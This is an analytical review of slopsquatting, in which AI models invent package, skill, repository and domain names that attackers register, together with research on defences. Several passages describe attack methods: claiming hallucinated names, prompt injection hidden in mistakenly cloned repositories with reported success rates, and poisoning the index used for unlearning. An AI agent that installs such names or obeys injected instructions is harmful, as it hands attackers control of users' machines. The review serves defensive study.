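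The study doesn't show why anyone registered these names. Models invent names that sound sensible, and a programmer starting a new project might choose the same one by chance. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, so it would have gained around 140,000 over the period. Comparing these names with equally plausible ones that no model had invented would show how many of the 25 were probably coincidences.

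On 30 April 2026, Churilov accidentally put his list of names that all five models had invented in a public repository, one day after sending it privately to PyPI's security team and Socket. The list stayed public until 7 November. This let him test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers, by comparing the names on the list with unpublished names that exactly four of the models had invented.

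After matching the names by length and by how often the models used them, he found that none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones had been registered. Publication therefore had no detectable effect, with a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

The test could have missed a real effect, though. Churilov calculates that it had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have had few readers. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outside user had made a public copy of the repository. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a list of invented names became well known.

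Models also suggest some names that attackers have used before. Churilov found at least 23 such names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that belonged to malicious packages the registries have since removed. npm has replaced its 13 with placeholders, so a developer who installs one at a model's suggestion no longer gets the malware.

These 23 names show that models can point people towards package names that attackers have used, but the attackers may not have chosen them because of AI. Many of the packages could have been ordinary typosquats, and a model might have learned a name from an article warning about it.

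### Reports of live attacks

To prove a slopsquatting attack, investigators would need to show that a model invented a package's name before anyone registered it, that the package was malicious, and that somebody installed it because of a model. Most reports establish only that the package was malicious, and even that is sometimes disputed.

In October 2025, Koi Security (2025) reported a campaign it named PhantomRaven, made up of 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. It said the attacker had chosen the names to exploit models' hallucinations. One package was called `unused-imports`, while the real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi Security argued that an AI assistant might suggest the shorter name, but didn't report testing whether any assistant did.

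A person could easily make the same mistake. The real package extends ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, and ESLint's older settings format lets developers leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix. Someone who has seen only the short name in a settings file might well try to install it. Koi Security also said it had found victims who installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. But its evidence was that other packages listed these packages as dependencies, which doesn't show where the developers got the names.

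*The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) identified 88 more packages from the same source and also called the names slopsquatting. But for one group, it says the attacker was betting on developers leaving out the first part of a name, which is a human error. Other packages imitated a company's private ones, as in dependency confusion. PhantomRaven seems to have mixed techniques, and AI may have contributed to some of the downloads.

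It is also uncertain whether PhantomRaven was an attack. In March 2026, the packages' author denied any malicious intent, telling Misal and Raj that the aim was to show companies their weaknesses. The packages secretly collected email addresses and details of developers' systems, which is more than such a demonstration needs. But Misal and Raj found no sign that the packages had sent out passwords or other secrets, whereas Koi Security had reported that they stole login credentials.

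Aikido reported that one of the PhantomRaven packages still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Aikido suggests that developers may have followed AI recommendations or outdated documentation, or reinstalled a package their projects already used.

The link to AI is even weaker in a campaign from August 2026, when an attacker published hundreds of malicious npm packages in 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses the term slopsquatting in its headline, but the article says the package names may be "randomly generated". The Hacker News (2026) repeated this caveat, while the headline of Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, states as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations.

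Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) gives a simpler explanation. The attacker seems to have automated the process and built many names by combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. Sonatype doesn't mention hallucinations. The packages were malicious, but without evidence that a model invents their names, there is no good reason to call them slopsquatting.

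An AI tool can also add a malicious package without inventing its name. VPNCentral's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* describes a code change from February 2026 that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The change added a package that already existed and that depended on another package containing malware. The model may have failed to check the added package.

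The reported case closest to the threat model is a near miss at the software company Softjourn in August 2026. According to Churchill, who relies on reports in The Register and the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua, an engineer's coding agent recommended a malicious package. Softjourn requires staff to check such recommendations by hand. The engineer found that the package's repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

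Churchill says that the model had invented the name and an attacker had registered it first. The repository's age supports this, because a model is unlikely to have learned about such a new package in training. But an agent with web access could also have found the package in a search, in which case the attacker only needed to advertise it. Churchill doesn't name the package, so other researchers can't test whether the model produces the name without web access.

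| Case | Did a model invent the name first? | Was the package malicious? | Did AI lead someone to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes | No | Probably, but nobody knows how often |
| `react-codeshift` | Almost certainly | No | Probably |
| One npm name in Churilov's study | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| PhantomRaven | Not shown | Disputed | Claimed but not shown |
| August 2026 campaign | Not shown | Yes | Unknown |
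| PromptMink | No | Yes, through a dependency | Apparently |
| Softjourn | Reported but not shown | Reported | Yes, but the engineer did not install it |

### Rare, or hard to see?

Slopsquatting still seems to be mostly a potential threat. Lanyado described the attack more than three years ago, and registering a name is free, yet the clearest example of malware under an invented name is one npm package with no known victims. By contrast, Churilov cites research that catalogued thousands of typosquatting attacks.

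Attackers may have better options than slopsquatting. AWS attributes attacks on several popular npm packages to a group linked to North Korea. In three of them, the attackers tricked a trusted maintainer and then published a malicious update to the real package. One of the three packages, axios, has more than 100 million downloads a week, while Eriksen's invented package had twelve in the five days after its first download.

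AWS calls slopsquatting an "emerging" technique but reports no actual case of it. It says attackers are beginning to probe AI systems that work with code and are writing malware meant to get past AI reviewers. It expects them to hide more instructions to those reviewers in their packages. This activity suggests that attackers are paying attention to AI tools, but deceiving a reviewer is different from registering a package name that a model has made up.

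Slopsquatting could also be more common than the record suggests, because the usual evidence doesn't show whether a model suggested the package's name. A company that finds a malicious package can study its code and count its downloads, but the conversation with the model is on the victim's computer or the AI company's servers, and the victim may not remember it. If the name is close to that of a real package, investigators will probably record the attack as ordinary typosquatting.

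A researcher might also fail to recognise an invented name. In the 2024 tests, 81% of the names each came from only one of the 16 models, so someone who tried a different model would usually not see the same name. Those tests produced 205,474 distinct names, about 90 times as many as Churilov followed. If people registered 1.1% of them, as in his study, there would be about 2,250 packages. Even if only a small share were malicious, that could mean dozens of attacks.

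The shortage of confirmed cases therefore suggests that slopsquatting hasn't caused a large, visible disaster, but it is weaker evidence that attackers aren't trying it. Researchers could learn more by testing whether models produce the names of malicious packages that registries have removed more often than similar names that nobody registered. The models would need to have no web access and to have been trained before those packages appeared. If they do produce the malicious packages' names more often, some attackers are probably choosing names that models invent. Investigators would still need victims' records of what their AI tools had suggested to find out whether anyone installed a package because an AI tool suggested it.

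## What other invented names can an attacker claim?

Slopsquatting can work with any name that a model may invent, that a stranger can register, and that an agent will fetch without checking who owns it. Package names meet these conditions, as do the names of skills, code repositories and web domains.

| What the model names | Who can claim it | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| A skill | Anyone who publishes in an open skill registry | Instructions and scripts to follow |
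| A code repository | Anyone who opens the missing account | Code and its documentation |
| A web domain | Anyone who buys it | A page, a file or a reply to a request |
| A link to code | Anyone who claims the missing domain or account | Code that runs on a website or while software is being built |

### Skills

Anthropic published its standard for skills in December 2025, and one catalogue, SkillsMP, already lists more than 1.7 million. Few people could browse a list that long, so many ask an agent to recommend a skill. A malicious skill can be hard to detect because its harmful part may be ordinary sentences that the agent reads as instructions, with no suspicious code for a scanner to find.

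In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often the recommended skills are invented. They gave 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations, four of them standalone models and eight of them agents. A third of the prompts were real questions from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. Each of the others gave the description of a popular published skill and asked for its name. The researchers counted a name as invented only if they found it neither in the skill registries nor on GitHub.

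On average, 36.0% of the names from models alone and 36.9% of those from agents were invented. Rates ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini on its own to 62.0% for an agent running the small model Ministral-3 8B. The average rate was higher for forum questions (43.1%) than for descriptions of real skills (29.4%), perhaps because many forum questions had no matching skill.

These rates are shares of distinct names, so they don't measure how often a user would get a bad recommendation. An agent that recommended one real skill 99 times and one invented skill once would have a rate of 50%. The systems also often recommended nothing. Claude Code named no skill for 90.9% of the prompts and invented only 81 names, but its rate was 34.6%.

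The study reports 5,669 distinct invented names, 410 of which came from more than one configuration. These figures don't fit the separate counts for the 12 configurations, which add up to 18,338. Even if every configuration had invented all 410 shared names, the counts would add up to only 10,179, so either the number of distinct names or the number of shared names must be too low.

Eleven of the 12 configurations could search the web, but Yuan and colleagues argue that searching often checks the wrong thing. Models tend to turn a task's description into a skill name, or to reuse the name of a well-known program. A search for those words finds plenty of pages, none of which shows that a skill with that name exists.

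The remaining configuration, Claude Opus 4.7, had no web search, but its training data ran until January 2026, after the standard appeared. Its rate was 36.7%, compared with 49.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search. This only weakly tests whether newer training data solves the problem, because the data could have included only skills from the standard's first weeks.

Models were also bad at checking skill names afterwards. When asked whether a skill existed, they rejected 91% of the names they had invented, but also 90% of the real ones. In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, most models could usually recognise their own invented packages. Yuan and colleagues attribute these results to the habits that led a model to invent the name. A simpler explanation is that the models had never learned which skills were real, since they did almost as badly with names that other models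 had invented.

Some invented names recur reliably when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven configurations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, the name it invented most often for that prompt appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten answers. For the open models, the average was 1.5 to 2.0.

A filter for misspellings would miss most of these names, since only 9.3% were close enough to a real skill's name to look like typos. The true share could be higher, because the researchers compared them with 22,805 real skills, a small fraction of those in SkillsMP.

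To test whether an agent would install such a skill, the researchers published a harmless one under a name Claude Code had repeatedly invented. In an isolated test environment, Claude Code recommended the name again and, when told to install it, found and installed the researchers' skill. The test shows the attack can work, but not how often real users would approve the installation.

### Safer recommendations are not always useful ones

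The most effective defence in the study was retrieval, which gives a model real names to choose from. For each request, a program found the ten skills with the most similar descriptions and told the model to recommend only from that list. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 prompts with four open models. They also measured how often a model named the right skill when one existed:

| Model | Invented names: without → with retrieval | Right skill: without → with retrieval |
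|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% → 10.0% | 2.2% → 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% → 0.9% | 16.5% → 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% → 0.6% | 20.7% → 16.0% |

Retrieval made the models much safer by cutting the average rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%, but they were not very useful with or without it. Even the best model with retrieval recommended the right skill only 16.0% of the time. Right answers became more common in two models and less common in the other two, and the average rose from about 10% to 14%. The models also gave slightly more recommendations with retrieval than without it. These results don't support the claim in the study's summary that retrieval "crippled the agent's usefulness".

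Asking a model to review its own recommendations was much less effective. It lowered the rate of invented names only to 33.2% and raised the share of prompts with no recommendation from 73.9% to 87.4%. Rejecting any name produced by only one configuration removed 92.8% of the invented names, but also more than half of the real ones.

Retrieval is also safe only if the listed skills are safe. If an attacker registers an invented name and the program adds new skills to its list automatically, the list will include the malicious skill, and the model may recommend it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that registries reserve the names that models invent most often. In the repeated-prompt test, the 500 most common names made up 57% of invented recommendations, so reserving them would help, but attackers could still register many rarer names.

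### Code repositories

A GitHub repository's address contains an account name and a repository name. People often remember only the repository name, so an agent asked to clone (copy) a repository may have to find or guess the account. If it guesses an account that doesn't exist, an attacker can create that account and decide what the agent receives.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call the deliberate use of such errors "adversarial hallucination squatting", or HalluSquatting. Their summary gives the maximum rate of invented names as 85% for cloning repositories and 100% for installing skills. The detailed results for repositories vary more widely, from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the repository.

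Most of that variation comes from the age of the repository. The researchers asked six models for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten projects that had appeared in 2025 and were popular at the time of the study, and 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018.

This is probably because the models' training data ended before the newer projects existed or had attracted much attention. The few new repositories that a model got right had appeared before its training data ended, which supports this explanation. But the older projects were also far more popular, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from that of popularity. The worst case is a new project that suddenly becomes popular, because many people ask for it before any model has learned where it is.

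An attacker can claim only some of the wrong addresses, because many of them used accounts that already belonged to somebody else. In 27% of the answers about new repositories, the model named an account that nobody had opened.

Searching the web helped much more with repositories than with skills. In tests of the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched first, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. The agent chose when to search, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but such a large gap leaves little doubt that searching helped. A search for a repository's name usually finds its real page, which shows the account. Searching worked less well for one project whose name was easily confused with another's.

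But agents don't always search. In Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs on new repositories and never gave a wrong address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs, and its average error rate was 71.5%. The wording of the request also mattered, but no wording was safe for every model. Gemini CLI, another coding agent, rarely searched and tried to clone from an account that nobody had registered in 26% of its runs.

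Spira and colleagues then tested whether an agent would obey instructions hidden in a repository it had fetched by mistake. They opened one of the invented accounts and ran simulated attacks on six coding assistants. The attacks succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the type of attack. In similar tests with skills, three personal assistants followed the hidden instructions in 40% to 100% of trials. These rates may not apply to other projects, because each test had only 10 or 20 trials and used a repository for which the models often invented the same wrong account.

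In the successful trials, the model invented an address, and the agent then treated a stranger's text as instructions, which is known as prompt injection. Preventing either failure would have stopped the attack. The researchers warn that criminals could use the technique to control many computers at once, but they experimented only on their own test resources. They informed the affected companies before publication and withheld details that attackers could copy.

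### Web domains

Models also invent web addresses. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that two models had made up. The researchers sent the models 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands and collected 2.1 million different addresses. Both were small, cheap models from 2025, and the researchers designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, so ordinary users of newer models would probably see fewer invented addresses.

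About 37% of the addresses didn't work, but most of those were no use to an attacker. Roughly half of the broken addresses were missing pages on real websites, and another 39.5% were invented subdomains of real domains, which only the domain's owner can normally create. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses, were on domains that nobody had registered. That is too few addresses to contain the 250,000 different domains in the headline figure, so if the breakdown is right, fewer than 88,000 domains were available to attackers.

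Unit 42 says that attackers are already exploiting these invented domains. It monitored the unregistered ones and found that scammers later registered several. Fifty-one days after the models produced one of the domains, it hosted a copy of a national postal service's website that offered a malicious Android app. Another hosted a fake online shop built with an AI coding assistant.

These cases show that models can predict some of the domains scammers will use, which could help defenders, but they aren't evidence that the scammers got the names from a model. The assistant helped write the fake shop's code, but Unit 42 presents no record of it suggesting the domain. Scammers have long combined a brand's name with an ordinary word, and a model inventing a web address for the brand is likely to do the same.

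One of Unit 42's examples supports this simpler explanation. A scammer had registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. With tens of thousands of domains on the watch list, some matches would also occur by chance. As with the registered package names in Churilov's study, a comparison with equally plausible names that no model had produced would show how many matches to expect by chance. The comparison also matters because Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such domains.

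Smaller tests with simpler questions have also found many bad addresses. *Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models* (Alger, 2025) describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked models how to log in to various services. The models gave the right address two-thirds of the time, but 30% of their answers pointed to domains that were unregistered, parked or inactive. An agent that uses such an address may send data there, or act on what comes back, before anyone notices.

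### Code delivered by link

Some software loads code directly from a web address, without an installer or a package registry. For example, a website can load a JavaScript library by linking to it. If a model makes up the link's domain, whoever registers that domain controls the code. The browser may fetch the code again each time someone opens the page, so an attacker can wait until the developer has tested a harmless file, then replace it with one that harms the website's visitors.

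*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (September 2025) looked for these and other invented components in code from four GPT and Llama models. The researchers built 439,138 prompts from Stack Overflow questions. They found invented domains and GitHub accounts in code for all five programming languages they tested. The models invented more components when the prompt explicitly asked for a recommendation.

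The worst results were for plugins used in continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of software. Most of the plugins the models recommended didn't exist. Developers add a plugin by giving its GitHub account, repository and version, and a model can make up any of the three. A malicious plugin could be especially harmful because it runs while the software is being built and could alter the program before anyone receives it. The models are now old, and the study doesn't show that attackers had claimed any of the invented plugins.

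### Unclaimed names in companies' documentation

An agent can also find an unclaimed name in a real document. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which tells AI agents how to use their websites or install their software. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Pandex reported that some of these files referred to packages or domains that nobody owned.

TechRadar reports that the researchers checked 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found at least one such name on about 2% of them (120). Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* counts 237 faulty references, some of which were only out of date. The two outlets report different numbers of files, 8,265 and 8,565.

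The researchers registered some of the names for harmless test packages. They received the first signal from a package after four minutes, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. According to Tom's Hardware, someone had already claimed one name and used it for real malware.

Here the error is in the documentation, not in the model, so even a model that never hallucinated could install the package.

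The two kinds of error can overlap. TechRadar lists renamed packages, copying mistakes and hallucinated documentation among the possible causes, but doesn't report how common each was. If a company used a model to write its llms.txt file, the model may have invented the name, as happened with the skills that spread `react-codeshift`. Either way, the company can remove the danger by correcting the file or registering the name itself, but an agent's user may have no way to tell that the official instructions are wrong.

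## What keeps an invented package from being installed?

The most reliable protection is to let an agent install only packages that somebody has already approved. Checking that a package exists is much weaker, because an attacker's package exists too. Changes to the model can make it name fewer nonexistent packages, but most of these changes depend on the same existence check. Other defences delay a malicious package, flag it as suspicious or limit the damage it can do.

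### Does the package exist?

If nobody has registered a package's name, checking that the package exists only blocks an installation that would have failed anyway. The check can still help an agent correct its code, and it could have kept `react-codeshift` out of the skills that spread it. But once an attacker registers the name, the attacker's package passes the check.

An invented name may also belong to an old package that does something else. In *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, the developer Tim Schipper (2026) looked up four names that Raj and Sahu's detector had flagged and found all four on PyPI. The `tabula` package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the well-known tool for extracting tables from PDFs is `tabula-py`. The `haystack` package searches the memory of running programs, while the toolkit for building AI applications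 is `haystack-ai`. The other two, `pil` and `faiss`, were also long out of date.

All four examples are also correct module names, which Raj and Sahu's program could mistake for package names, so they don't show that a model recommended the wrong packages. The danger comes when the module is missing and a developer or agent tries to install a package with the module's name.

The check can also flag a correct name as invented, because some correct names aren't in the registry, such as the Ember modules in Churilov's study. Schipper looked up the 34 package names in install commands that his coding agents had proposed in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was a program he had written and never published. Python's built-in modules cause the same problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that counting them as invented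 raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

### Blocking names as the model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a program that waits for the model to write `pip install` in a block of code. It then blocks every token that can't lead to a name on a list of permitted packages. Let A be the set of tokens that can still lead to a listed name, and z_v the model's score for token v. The probability of choosing v becomes:

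P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

The sum covers every token u in A. If the list contained only `pandas` and `pillow`, a model that had written "pa" could continue only towards `pandas` and couldn't end the name early.

When PackMonitor used a list of 706,618 PyPI packages, five small models named no unlisted packages. Without PackMonitor, such packages made up 3.3% to 8.4% of their package references. The zero follows from the study's design, because the same list was used to decide which packages were invented. Answers took only 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer with PackMonitor, an increase of 7% to 28%. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, didn't change, but those problems rarely need an install command, so PackMonitor could have had little effect on them.

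Blocking a wrong package name doesn't give the model the right one. Once the model has started an install command, it has to finish with a listed name. Similarly, models in Menxhiqi and Marinova's tests had to fill in a required product field. One model, CodeLlama, named 1,514 packages with PackMonitor and 1,004 without it. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the packages suited the tasks.

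PackMonitor's protection also depends on its list of allowed packages. An up-to-date copy of PyPI's index includes any package an attacker has registered, while an older copy leaves out new packages, whether malicious or legitimate. A company could instead have PackMonitor enforce its own approved list as the model writes. The tested version doesn't cover import statements or the files in which projects list their dependencies. It also needs access to the model's token scores, so customers of most commercial models would have to rely on the provider to add it.

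### Other defences that leave the model unchanged

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* compares seven defenses that don't require retraining the model. It tests them on eight small open models, using 4,000 stored requests for package recommendations, divided equally among Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

Retrieval worked best overall, cutting the average rate of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%. The rate fell by 10.7 percentage points in Python, 23.4 in Ruby and 24.9 in Rust, but rose by 12.7 in JavaScript. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or retrieval settings, so the JavaScript result may not apply to other systems, but it is a reason for developers to test retrieval separately for each language.

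Two simpler methods, greedy decoding and self-refinement, each lowered the average to 25.6%. In greedy decoding, the model always chooses the most likely next token. In self-refinement, it reviews and corrects its own answer up to five times. DoLa, a more complex method that favours tokens whose probability rises in the model's later layers, raised the average to 38.0%, mainly because it worked very badly with the two DeepSeek models.

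Some methods also damaged the code. Nudging, in which a second model replaces tokens when the first is unsure, left syntax errors in 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs. Greedy decoding caused almost no syntax errors in six of the eight models. It also offered the best balance between fewer invented names and useful recommendations, but that comparison seems to have left out retrieval. The omission matters because retrieval made skill recommendations safer, but they were still not often right.

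The researchers then put nonexistent package names into the requests. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall rate of invented packages in the ordinary test, between 7.6% and 24.9% depending on the language. With the fake names, its rate rose to between 46.6% and 76.6%. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. According to the researchers, the other methods can't check whether a package exists, and a fake name in the request makes the model more likely to repeat it. Self-refinement doesn't look anything up either, but it gives the model a chance to use what it already knows. That fits the earlier finding that models can often recognise their own invented packages.

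### Training the model to forget

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, retrained two DeepSeek coding models with a method called adaptive unlearning. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a request and names the packages it would use.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.
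4. When a request stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

Training tries to make the following total as small as possible:

L = 1.00 × L_real + 1.25 × L_invented + 1.00 × L_other

L_real is high when the model gives real names a low probability, L_invented when it gives invented names a high probability, and L_other when it gives the surrounding text a low probability. Without L_other, the models became much worse at coding and sometimes didn't stop generating text.

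The rate of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in the 16-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, but the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. A simpler method, which only trains the model to avoid invented names, reduced the larger model's rate less, to 13.8%, but left its coding score almost unchanged. A developer of such a model would have to choose between fewer invented packages and better code.

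The test was also narrow. Its 40 requests were rewordings of the 20 used in training, which the researchers had chosen because they led to many invented packages. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks.

An attacker can seriously undermine adaptive unlearning by registering an invented name before training. The program then finds the name in the index, treats it as real and trains the model to recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning", and nothing in the process would reveal it. They recommend using a copy of the index that somebody has checked for such packages. The risk is probably small for any one name, since within six months people had registered only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study.

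### Approved lists, lockfiles and waiting periods

In *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* (April 2026), the software developer Andrew Nesbitt recommends defences that work outside the model, but he reports no tests.

An approved list lets an agent install only packages that somebody has checked. This stops a new malicious package whatever its name, unless a reviewer approves it by mistake. Companies already restrict their automatic build systems this way to prevent dependency confusion. The drawback is that reviewing takes work, and developers have to wait for it whenever they need a package that isn't on the list.

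A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses. An agent that installs only from the lockfile can't add an invented package. But when a task needs a new package, the lockfile has to change, and an invented name can get in with that change. Nesbitt advises that the agent propose the change and wait for a person to review it before installing anything, which makes the protection depend on how well that person reviews it.

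With a waiting period, agents can't install a package version until some time after its publication. Nesbitt suggests 24 to 72 hours, because registries remove most malicious packages within days. A wait of that length would have protected users from the malicious litellm releases, which PyPI quarantined after two and a half hours.

A three-day delay on installing new packages is less effective against slopsquatting, because the attacker can wait. If an invented name would bring ten installs a month, the delay prevents only about one of them. It helps mainly if somebody finds the malware within those three days, which is less likely for an obscure package than for a popular one. One PhantomRaven package was still being downloaded months after Koi Security reported the campaign, and a three-day delay would not have stopped those downloads.

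Nesbitt also suggests rejecting packages that are too new or have too few users. A stricter threshold would catch more malicious packages, including the one Softjourn's engineer noticed, but it would reject more legitimate new projects. Attackers can inflate a download count by downloading their own package repeatedly.

He also suggests requiring provenance attestations, which are signed records of how and where a package was built. These make it harder to publish a malicious update through a stolen account. They protect less against slopsquatting, because an attacker could get a genuine attestation for a package he built himself.

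### Looking for suspicious packages

A program can also check a package's registry entry for warning signs. Raj and Sahu's detector first checks whether the package exists. If it does, a classifier of 400 decision trees evaluates it using ten features. Eight come from the package's name, and the other two are the number of listed maintainers and whether the entry links to GitHub.

Raj and Sahu built the detector into a simple coding agent that tries again when a package looks suspicious, then hands the task to a larger model if the second attempt also fails. On 300 requests, 186 first answers passed the detector, and 28 more passed on the second attempt. The larger model received 85 tasks and passed on only 14. Both models are from the Llama family and often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu suggest using a backup model from a different family, but did not test one.

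In total, 76% of the tasks ended with code that the detector accepted. That doesn't mean the packages were safe or right for the task, because the same detector was used to measure success.

In a separate test, a rule that used only the two facts about maintainers and GitHub scored slightly higher than the elaborate classifier, averaging 0.99 compared with 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 invented packages. A package that doesn't exist has no maintainers or GitHub link, so the results may also not apply to packages that attackers have registered. Raj and Sahu did not test fake metadata, and an attacker could easily add a GitHub link. Legitimate new packages could also look suspicious for months.

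Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, propose a detector that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%, while a recently registered package with no listed author starts at 30%. The second figure is the researchers' own judgement, and they give it the weight of ten past cases, three of them bad. If reviewers later find s bad packages and f harmless ones among those flagged, the estimate becomes:

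(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

The estimated probability that a package is bad would fall from 30% to 10% after 20 packages had all proved harmless. A company could set two thresholds, blocking packages above the higher one and sending those between the two to a reviewer.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 code samples from six models. When it used only the registry check, 95.6% of its flags were correct, and it found 88.1% of the samples with invented imports. When it also used the metadata, 91.5% of its flags were correct, and it found the same share of those samples. All ten extra flags were for two packages that exist on PyPI, so the study automatically counted those flags as errors. The detector gave each package a probability of about 30%, so a system that blocked packages at 50% would have let both through. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either package is malicious.

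None of the 1,134 samples from realistic programming tasks contained an invented import. This is compatible with Churilov's rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, because the realistic tasks mostly involved well-known libraries and Churilov also counted install commands. But on routine work, nearly every warning from such a detector could be a false alarm, and developers may learn to ignore the warnings.

### Limiting the damage

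Some defences let the agent install a malicious package but restrict what its code can do. Nesbitt recommends turning off installation scripts, as npm now does by default. Python's pip option `--only-binary :all:` has a similar effect because it blocks source distributions, but it rules out packages without a prebuilt version. Neither measure stops malicious code from running when a program loads the package.

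An isolated environment protects against that too, at least while the agent is working. Nesbitt recommends giving the agent network access only while it downloads packages, and keeping passwords and other credentials out of its reach. Malicious code then has little to steal and no easy way to send it anywhere. But if the finished program still contains the package, the malicious code can do harm when somebody runs the program on an ordinary computer.

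### What registries can do

A registry can protect all its users by blocking the registration of a name. According to Churilov, PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. It also treats some different spellings as the same name, so an attacker can't register a variant that differs only in capital letters or punctuation. On npm, scopes and the placeholders that replace removed malware keep outsiders from claiming some names, but a placeholder helps only after someone has found the malware.

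Registries could also reserve the names that models invent most often. The 88 Python names that all five models in Churilov's study invented account for about 39% of the invented references in it, so blocking a short list could prevent many bad installations. The benefit would probably be smaller across all the models in use, because most invented names in the 2024 tests appeared in only one model's output. Reserving names would also keep them from honest programmers, who may want the same sensible names for their own projects.

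Registries could use their logs of failed installations to choose which names to reserve. Nesbitt points out that a failed installation often means that a model has invented a name, so the logs would show which names attackers are likely to want. Registries would need to sort the logs carefully, because private packages such as Schipper's program can also cause failed requests. They would also have to keep the logs secret, since the logs would be just as useful to an attacker.

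Reporting invented names to a registry can be difficult. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and that its support site sent him to a bug bounty program, which didn't suit his findings. He took them to Socket instead.

### Who bears the cost, and what have researchers tested?

| Defence | Who bears most of the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor | Whoever runs the model, and users who wait slightly longer | Five small models, with automatically generated requests |
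| Retrieval and self-refinement | Whoever runs the model | Eight small models, with stored requests |
| Adaptive unlearning | The model's developer, and users if the code gets worse | Two models, with 40 stored requests |
| Approved lists and lockfiles | Reviewers, and developers who wait for them | Advice only |
| Waiting periods | Developers who need a new release | Advice only |
| Metadata classifiers | Authors of new packages, and users who deal with false alarms | A simple agent with 300 stored requests, and 1,734 stored code samples |
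| Blocked scripts and isolation | Developers whose packages need scripts or network access | Advice only |
| Names blocked by the registry | Registry staff, and programmers who wanted the names | Reviews of one list of invented names |

The defences with the most test results are not necessarily the strongest. An approved list blocks unlisted packages by design, which needs no experiment to confirm. But none of these studies measured how often reviewers approve a bad package or how much work the list delays.

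Raj and Sahu's system is the only one in the table tested as part of an agent, and that agent wrote code but didn't install anything. In a better test, researchers would place harmless packages under invented names in a private copy of a registry, then give a current coding agent ordinary tasks with and without each defence. They could count how many planted packages the agent installed and how many tasks it failed because the defence blocked a package it needed.
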